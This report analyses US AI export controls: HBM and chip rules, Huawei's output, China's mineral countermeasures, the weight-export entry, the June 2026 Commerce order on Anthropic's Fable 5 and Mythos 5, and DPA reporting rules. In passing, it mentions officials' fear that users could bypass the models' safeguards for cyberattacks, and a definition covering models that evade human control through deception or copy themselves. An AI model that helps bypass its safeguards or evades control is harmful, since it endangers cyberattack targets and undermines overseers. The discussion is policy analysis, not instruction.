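In December 2024 BIS began to control HBM sold separately from a processor. The control covers any stack with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack of HBM2E, a generation from 2020, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimeters, a density of about 4.2, so even old HBM needs a license. The foreign direct product rule extends the requirement to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. Huawei bought large amounts of Samsung's memory before the control took effect.

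### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in 2020 but unknowingly went on making Huawei's dies. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered dies from TSMC that matched the design in Huawei's Ascend 910B. In October 2024, the research company TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the US government. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

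CSIS reports that 2 million dies were ordered through shell companies, while the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) puts the total for 2023 and 2024 at nearly 3 million. A 910C needs two dies, so the stock was enough for 1 million to 1.5 million of these chips. Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. TSMC's dies could therefore have covered all of that year's production, though nobody outside Huawei knows how many it used. A teardown of the 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

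This supports Representative Moolenaar's argument that Huawei's progress relied on foreign parts and weakens the claim that Huawei's growth up to 2025 shows the controls backfiring. The Ascend 950 is a better test of that claim because it depends much more on SMIC. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months but thought SMIC could take over. It estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei, it estimated, needed at most 20,000 a month to make millions of dies.

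### How many chips Chinese companies make

| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | China | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | Huawei | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| IDC | Huawei | 812,000 | – |
| IDC | All Chinese makers | 1.65 million | – |
| Epoch AI | Huawei | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| DIGITIMES | Chinese high-end cloud chips | about 900,000 | 2.12 million |

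Pan and Chen (2026) report the market research firm IDC's figures in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks*. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) gives growth of 136 percent, which implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, little more than half of IDC's count. IDC's count is probably higher because it included weaker cards.

Forecasts of Huawei's chip output made in 2025 were far too low. In December 2025, CFR deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000 chips, double the highest public estimate, and later counts matched it. CFR's conclusion still holds, because it had calculated that even this many chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power. But the error is a reason to be careful with forecasts that Huawei will grow slowly.

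Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 from the memory Huawei could obtain:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with ordinary, slower memory instead of HBM
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, while the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship have that of 23 million. Only 16 percent of the Huawei chips use Chinese HBM. If Huawei had no other HBM, its computing power could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half of the estimated 2026 supply of that model.

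Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives Huawei an even smaller share, less than 1 percent of the computing power its American competitors produce. But it counts only 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips and compares them with the chips of several American companies.

Analysts also disagree about how good each chip is. Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, while Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at about half an H100. Huawei advertises 2,000 trillion operations a second at 4 bits, which is close to the H100's figure at 8 bits. The 950's TPP is therefore about 8,000, half the H100's, so Epoch AI's rating is the fairer one for computing power.

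Huawei has since moved the release of its next model, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. If the chip doubles the 950's computing power, as Huawei plans, it will roughly match one that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. CFR expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by the second half of 2027, up from five times in late 2025.

### The domestic share of China's market

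IDC found that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 55 percent and AMD's 4 percent. The investment bank Bernstein put Nvidia's 2025 share lower, at about 40 percent, and expected it to fall to 8 percent in 2026, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Bernstein may have measured revenue rather than cards, or defined the market differently.

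TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), published the day after President Trump announced the H200 sales, made the best-known projection for 2026, a domestic share of about 50 percent. It assumed that the H200 and similar imports would take nearly 30 percent, but Beijing then kept most of those chips out. By August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) had raised the projected domestic share to nearly 90 percent.

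Market share can jump like that with very little new production. If Nvidia had shipped nothing to China in 2025, the same 1.65 million Chinese cards would have made up 91 percent of the market instead of 41. Chinese production is growing, but market share mostly measures how many foreign chips the two governments allow in. It also excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Whether the controls caused the growth

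Chip self-sufficiency was Chinese policy long before 2022. Since 2014, Beijing has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the industry. It aimed to supply 70 percent of domestic demand by 2025 but reached about 30 percent. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* attributes much of the shortfall to customers, who preferred better foreign products regardless of what officials told them.

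CSIS argues that the controls changed these customers' minds. A factory that might lose its American supplier next year has a reason to buy a worse Chinese tool today. The Chinese toolmaker earns revenue and learns what goes wrong in daily use. Chinese companies supplied 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment sold in China before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Investors seem to share CSIS's view. SMIC's shares rose as much as 9 percent after BIS announced the remote access rule in November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

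The timing supports CSIS's claim about customers, since years of subsidies had achieved much less. Its evidence on technology is weaker. CSIS acknowledges that the gains in equipment probably came mostly from factories making older kinds of chips, such as SMIC's 28-nanometer lines, and that controls have kept China from producing chips beyond the 7-nanometer generation. CFR cites the same limit as evidence that the controls work. CSIS and CFR can both be right, because a protected industry can win its home market while falling further behind the best foreign products.

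CSIS also cites a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers reportedly built in Shenzhen with parts from older ASML machines. A working Chinese EUV machine would remove the most important limit on SMIC, but Epoch AI doesn't expect one to matter before 2030 and expects SMIC's transistor density to remain about half of TSMC's until then.

### How chip and equipment controls can conflict

US chip controls increase demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, because Chinese cloud companies order them when they can't import Nvidia's. Equipment and memory controls limit Huawei's output when its suppliers can't get enough tools or memory. Together, these controls cause a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing scarce components, according to Inc. Russia (2026).

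Higher prices hurt Chinese AI developers now, but they also give Huawei more money for factories and memory. The chip controls therefore help pay for China's effort to escape the equipment controls. How much this matters depends on what Huawei can buy with the money. If SemiAnalysis is right, SMIC's advanced capacity is growing despite the controls, so Huawei can probably put extra revenue to use there. HBM is harder to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that even smuggling ten times China's expected 2028 production of usable HBM would only bring Huawei to 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

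Selling Nvidia chips to China would give it more computing power but could slow the growth of its own chip industry. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) argued that banning the H20 would cost American companies revenue they need for research and speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. This argument is strongest if each imported chip replaces a Chinese one. As long as Huawei has more orders than it can fill, most imports add to China's computing power instead. The almost 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 would have matched Huawei's entire expected production for the year. If Huawei's memory shortage eases, imports will start to take sales from it, which will strengthen the case for selling.

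Equipment controls have a similar side effect on toolmakers. They give Naura, a Chinese equipment company, customers that might otherwise have bought from Applied Materials. New tools take many years to develop, so this drawback comes later than the controls' benefit. The United States restricts components for Chinese toolmakers to delay it further. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow Huawei and SMIC.

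### Beijing's orders to buy Chinese

China's government has begun to require the use of domestic technology rather than only encourage it. In November 2025 it told new data center projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026). A month later it began requiring chipmakers to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment when they add capacity. It also plans to invest about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) in data centers over five years, with at least 80 percent of core technology from Chinese companies.

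These orders make it harder to separate the effect of the controls from that of Chinese policy. The controls gave Beijing a good argument for the orders, but repealing the controls wouldn't cancel the orders, so Huawei would still have guaranteed customers.

### Mineral restrictions and the November 2026 threat

China also controls materials that foreign chipmakers need. It is the leading producer of germanium and, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. On December 3, 2024, a day after the United States announced the HBM controls and restrictions on about 140 companies, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

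China imposed rare earth controls in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, not chip rules. In October 2025 it extended them to some foreign products made with Chinese materials. King & Wood Mallesons' *China's Major Escalation Of Export Control Measures* (2025) calls this approach highly similar to the American foreign direct product rule. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a trade truce that month, China suspended many of these measures for a year. The truce came to depend on an unwritten agreement that China would keep exporting minerals and the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions.

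The remote access rule strained that bargain. On November 17, 2026, the day after the rule's release, China's Commerce Ministry said it violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week. On November 24, with the rule already in effect, China extended the suspension of its gallium, germanium and antimony ban to January 27, 2027. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, confirmed that a separate ban on exports to American military users remains in force.

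In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, said she thought Beijing was showing restraint because it saw Trump as its best hope of preventing further controls and would avoid breaking the truce. The short extension also preserves the threat, since Beijing can let the extension lapse soon after the truce expires on January 10.

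China imposed new export controls on certain advanced robots and their components on November 30, but they apply to all countries, and Beijing cited national security. The next day, the Commerce Ministry complained about the chip rule again but announced no countermeasure, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

### The cost to American and allied suppliers

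Nvidia's losses are the easiest to measure. The company first expected a $5.5 billion charge for the H20, which is the figure ITIF cites, but the actual charge was $4.5 billion. That amount did not include sales Nvidia could have made later.

Among toolmakers, Applied Materials expected the October 2022 rules to cost it up to $2.5 billion in sales in its 2023 fiscal year, and Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in 2023. In 2024, economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used share prices to estimate that export controls on Chinese customers had cut $130 billion from the market value of the American companies that supplied them. That estimate covers more than chips, and a fall in share prices reflects investors' fears as well as lost sales.

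Actual equipment sales to China were much stronger than these figures suggest, because Chinese factories bought whatever they still could. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 percent in 2022 to 36 percent in 2024. American toolmakers told CSIS that their sales in China were often still rising, but much more slowly than if Chinese customers had not been replacing American tools.

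## Export-control orders on AI models

Chip controls limit the chips a developer can use to train and run a model. They do not stop a foreign customer from using a finished American model over the internet or running a copy of it. The United States has tried twice to control models directly. In January 2025 BIS issued a public rule on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter imposing controls on two of its models. The order took effect immediately and lasted 18 days.

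### Entry 4E091 and model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list. The entry covered the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. That threshold is about 2.6 times the compute Meta reported for Llama 3.1, and reaching it would have taken Meta's 16,000 H100s about six months.

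A developer needed a license to send such weights to any country. An exception covered most transfers to companies based in the United States and its 18 closest allies, if they met security conditions when storing the weights outside those countries. BIS would presume denial for companies based anywhere else.

BIS also used its control over chips to regulate foreign models. The rule, reprinted in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the EAR to model weights produced in foreign data centers with controlled chips. A French developer that trained a large enough closed model on Nvidia chips in France would have needed an American license to send the weights to a company in India, and BIS would probably have refused it.

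The rule exempted model weights that anyone can download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. It also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, since restricting a model's export achieves little when an equivalent is free. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a license.

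More efficient training would have made the entry less effective. Cunningham estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold. An American company that trained an equally capable closed model with the same amount of compute could have exported the weights without a license.

BIS did not try to restrict ordinary use of a model. Under its conditions for approved foreign data centers, access through a programming interface was "not prohibited." Operators had to prevent users from extracting the weights, and any interface that could leak them within six months had to be narrow and thoroughly reviewed. For one terabyte of weights, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second.

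BIS's decision in May 2025 not to enforce the rule also covered the control on model weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The control remained in the regulations until BIS rescinded the rule in November 2026, so it was still there during the dispute with Anthropic. Enforcing it would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers when customers used the models.

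### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave fewer customers access to it.

Three days after the release, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to the text in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours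 it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Officials worried that people could bypass the models' safeguards and use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that a tester had found a narrow weakness, that the software flaws it exposed were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find the same flaws. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

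On June 26 Lutnick lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of government-approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30.

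### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick relied on one section of ECRA and one of the EAR, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

The first, ECRA section 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It mentions informing a person that a license is required, which helps Commerce. But it applies to technologies that agencies have identified through a joint process, which must include public notice and comment. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). BIS could point out that in 2018 it asked for comments on a list of candidate technologies that included AI, but that is weak support for an order on two particular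 models eight years later.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He said BIS does not necessarily consult other departments on is-informed letters as it does on license applications (S&P Global, 2026). His answer works for the second ground, which lets BIS act by letter, but it does not address the House members' question of how a technology comes under section 4817.

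The second ground, EAR section 744.22(b), lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported capabilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk, but calls a worldwide requirement on this ground unprecedented. Commerce could argue that only a worldwide order would work, because Anthropic could not tell a Chinese intelligence officer from a student in Canada. But most online services have the same problem, so if that justified a worldwide order, the regulation's list of countries would hardly limit BIS.

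### Whether a model is "technology"

The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the drawings for a machine. The word "models" has appeared in that definition since at least 1996, but it did not refer to AI systems like Claude. Lutnick's letter did not identify the other item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that weights fit the definition of "technology" best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. He also suggests that a model's answers could count as technology. If Fable 5 explained how to develop a controlled hacking tool, the explanation might be information necessary to develop that tool, and the user would plainly have received it.

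That theory would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued. He restricted the models themselves, and most of their output was unrelated to controlled items. An order restricting only dangerous answers would have let lawyers use Fable 5 for contracts, provided Anthropic's filters worked. Whether they did was in dispute.

### Whether using a model is an export

A customer who uses Claude sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch, since the customer never sees its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Its older advice on cloud computing supports the same conclusion, as does its decision not to restrict interface access in the AI Diffusion Rule.

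The Commerce Department's best response is probably to point to distillation. A developer that trains its own model on Claude's answers gains part of what makes Claude valuable without receiving the weights.

The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. Software companies usually give customers object code, which computers run, rather than the source code that programmers write. A skilled person can recover some of the source code from the object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. But even those customers receive a copy of the program, whereas a Claude user receives only answers.

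Commerce would also have to address the EAR's exemption for published software and technology. Anthropic had not published the weights, so the exemption would not normally apply. But if Commerce argued that giving someone access to a model amounts to giving them the model, Anthropic could reply that it had already published Fable 5 by giving the general public access.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote use of a model. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power doesn't settle the question, because BIS based that rule on how someone abroad uses controlled chips, and Anthropic can serve a foreign customer from chips that never leave the United States.

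Sanctions law was another possibility. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury Department already bans some cloud services to Russia. However, that law protects the exchange of "informational materials," which might include a chatbot's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter.

### Foreign nationals inside the United States

When a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, even in conversation, the EAR treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign person, but a Chinese citizen with a green card does not.

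Under the usual rules, the employer checks whether it would need a license to send the technology to Canada. Lutnick's order removed that step by requiring a license for foreign persons of every nationality. The AI Diffusion Rule had been more lenient, exempting permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, even if they worked directly with model weights.

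The legal case for the June order was strongest where it applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, because some of them could access the weights. But as Rozenshtein points out, these staff could include the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June 26 letter let the foreign staff work with Mythos 5 again, but not with Fable 5.

American customers had a similar problem. If a bank in Ohio had built Fable 5 into its programming software, it could have been making a deemed export each time a programmer who was an Indian citizen on a work visa used the software. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including automated systems that send requests to a model without anyone choosing it.

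### The Legion lawsuit

On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged the order by suing the government in federal court in Washington. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were protected informational materials.

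Legion dropped the case after Lutnick withdrew the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, July 7, 2026). No judge ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended, if it was too short to litigate and is likely to happen again. The 18-day order might have qualified, but Legion had little reason to continue the suit once it had the model back.

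### A private letter or a public rule

The letter was fast, and if officials were right about the danger, even a few weeks of drafting could have been too long. A letter is also easy to withdraw, and Lutnick needed only another letter to restore Mythos 5 for selected users.

BIS had used such letters for years to stop chip and equipment sales to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The June letter was much broader than a letter about one buyer. It named two models but covered every foreign person and, in practice, affected every American customer.

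Other developers also could not tell what would bring them a similar order. The House members asked whether competing models, including ones anyone could download, had the same capabilities. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so some observers suspected that the company was being punished. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, as the body that does such assessments. A published standard would have let outsiders compare Anthropic's models with its competitors'.

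A public rule might have taken only days or weeks longer than the letter, since BIS can skip the usual comment period. BIS can put an item in a temporary category, 0Y521, while it works out a permanent control. It did this in January 2020 for software that uses neural networks to analyze satellite images, and the rule took effect on publication. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models.

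Deciding what the rule covers would be harder. BIS can define a chip by its TPP, but a compute threshold like the one in 4E091 would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same, because they shared an underlying model and differed in their safeguards. A rule based on dangerous capabilities would need agreed tests that are updated for new models and new ways around their safeguards. This difficulty is a good reason to keep letters for emergencies, but it does not justify keeping a letter secret once the company has complied. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later.

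The order may have influenced companies that did not receive it. Kessler told the House hearing that developers now knew BIS had "tools" it could use if they did not follow the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary government review of models before release. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

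Commerce could have sent similar letters to other developers since June without the public knowing. Kessler's testimony suggests that BIS wanted to keep the option. The November 2026 rule also authorized BIS to use such letters to stop shipments to data centers that might serve Chinese customers, but that power covers advanced chips, servers and related technology rather than access to a model.

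## The Defense Production Act survey power and the 2024 reporting rule

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, officials and the company disagreed about what tests of the models had shown. The government had tried to collect such test results routinely a few years earlier. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report to Commerce under the survey power in section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). BIS sent out a survey in January 2024 and proposed a rule that September requiring quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order before BIS finalized the rule.

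### What section 705 allows

The president can obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," according to the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. He can also make companies keep records and submit reports, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer or enforce the act. In 2003 Congress specified that this power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. Presidents have delegated this work to the Commerce Department, which assigns it to BIS.

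Before using the Defense Production Act's survey power, the government must define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* reprints the regulations that require companies to answer its surveys. A company can't refuse because it promised a customer confidentiality, and it can't send totals when BIS asks for details. BIS has discretion to exempt a company that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the subject of the survey, or has been in business for less than a year. The exemption for new companies could matter in AI, where a well-funded startup can train a large model in its first year.

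If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it. A company that still refuses is in contempt of court. Willful refusal is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is less than the price of one H100, so a large developer would worry more about the court order and the possible prison sentence.

BIS treats all survey answers as confidential. It can release them only if the head of BIS decides that withholding them would harm the national defense. Anyone who willfully leaks them faces the same penalties as someone who refuses to answer.

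Section 705 gives the president the survey power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter," but it is also one of the parts of the act that expire. The government could argue that a reporting duty survives a lapse like the one in late 2025, and a company could reasonably argue that it does not.

### An ordinary survey

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also used section 705 to ask American companies about older, less advanced chips from Chinese factories. According to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*, BIS received data from 97 companies that build such chips into cars, medical devices and other products. It also surveyed 22 chip suppliers.

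About 44 percent of the companies using the chips couldn't tell whether their products contained any made by Chinese-owned foundries. Another 38 percent knew that some did, and 17 percent could rule it out. BIS estimated that these chips made up 2.8 percent of the chips in the products, but that about two thirds of the products, by revenue, probably contained at least one.

These figures were useful because many suppliers did not know whether they would comply with a law that, starting in December 2027, will stop federal agencies from buying products with chips from certain Chinese companies. BIS published the results in December 2024 as percentages and anonymous quotations. The survey had a defined subject and ended with a report, as most section 705 surveys do.

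### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order gave Commerce 90 days to require information from AI developers "on an ongoing basis" (Federal Register, 2023). The requirement applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models." The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

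Nobody can measure a model's abilities before its developer has trained it, so the order also set technical thresholds, which Commerce could later change:

- **Models in general:** more than 10²⁶ operations in training.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA:** more than 10²³ operations.
- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training, on machines in one data center with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

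Biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have missed nearly all of them. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if the owner trained no models itself.

### What 10²⁶ operations means in chips and days

At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second assumed earlier for an H100 in practice, one chip would need about 2.9 million days:

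10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 2.9 million days

Dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the training run:

- 16,000 H100s: about 181 days
- 50,000 H100s: about 58 days
- 100,000 H100s: about 29 days

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A well-equipped university could reach it, since doing so would take 29 days on 100 H100s.

The cluster threshold is based on theoretical speed. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. A cluster that size could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for reporting a model, in about a month. A developer with 16,000 H100s would not have had to report its cluster, but would have had to report a six-month training run that passed 10²⁶ operations.

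Unlike TPP, these thresholds do not adjust for bit length, so 50,000 H100s would meet the cluster threshold if their owner counted the faster 8-bit operations. The order did not specify a number format. Its phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests using the fastest format suitable for training, but a company near the limit would have had an incentive to use a slower one.

### The January 2024 survey

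BIS sent its first questionnaire on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Developers had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have a common standard for running them, so officials would have had trouble comparing results across companies.

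No specific company is publicly known to have completed the survey. BIS later mentioned companies that had, but did not name them or say how many there were. Anthropic and OpenAI commented on the rule BIS proposed afterwards, which shows that they expected it to affect them, but not that either had completed the survey.

The secrecy results partly from section 705's confidentiality rule. BIS could publish percentages for 97 users of older chips without exposing any of them, but with perhaps a dozen AI developers, even a total could reveal one company's plans to its competitors. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government learned anything new from the survey.

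### The September 2024 proposed rule

On September 9, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports regular. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), it described the January questionnaire as a pilot. The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies and other organizations formed under American law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. A legally separate foreign subsidiary appears to fall outside that definition, so an American company might have avoided reporting a cluster that its Irish subsidiary owned.

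The Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) contains the full procedure:

1. The company emails BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15 if it has trained a model above the threshold, acquired a cluster above the threshold, or plans to do either within six months.
2. BIS sends questions, and the company has 30 days to answer them.
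3. If an answer is incomplete, the company has 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS needs clarification, the company has 7 days to respond but can ask for more time.
5. Once the company has nothing left to report, it confirms this for seven more quarters.

Suppose a frontier developer planned in March to start a 29-day training run on August 1. It would have had to notify BIS by April 15. If BIS had sent its questions on May 1, the answers would have been due by May 31, two months before training began. But if the developer had decided in late April to start on June 1, the run could have ended before the next notice was due on July 15, so quarterly reporting would not have given officials early warning of runs planned at short notice.

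BIS's questions had to cover four subjects:

- **Training:** current and planned work on dual-use foundation models, and how the company protects the training process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights:** who owns and possesses them, and the physical and digital security around them.
- **Safety tests:** the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company did about them.
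- **Other risks:** anything else about safety, reliability or national security.

BIS was especially interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence events or copy itself. The rule did not set a minimum test result, and BIS could not have used it to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The rule also did not say which tests to run, so a company that tested less would have had less to report.

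BIS raised the connection speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data center. It left biological models for a separate survey. BIS expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Split equally among 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is a small burden for a company that can afford 100,000 H100s.

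*Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Anthropic asked BIS to require reports twice a year instead of quarterly and to allow more time to answer questions. OpenAI wanted standardized questions and limits on how the government could use the answers, but neither company objected to compulsory reporting as such.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. BIS had planned to add the reporting duty to its survey regulations as section 702.7. In July 2026, those regulations still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

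The revocation did not change section 705. BIS had received its survey power through a 2012 order, so a later president could propose the same rule without new legislation, as long as Congress keeps the act in force. BIS can also still send a one-time survey. In June 2026 it could have used section 705 to demand Anthropic's test results for Fable 5, though Anthropic could have delayed by waiting for a subpoena and then a court order.

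### The dispute over authority

BIS argued that AI models are part of the industrial base because makers of military vehicles, satellites and cybersecurity software already use them. If defense suppliers will depend on the best models, the government has to know who is developing them and whether it should support more development. It also has to know whether a model is reliable enough for uses where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage it.

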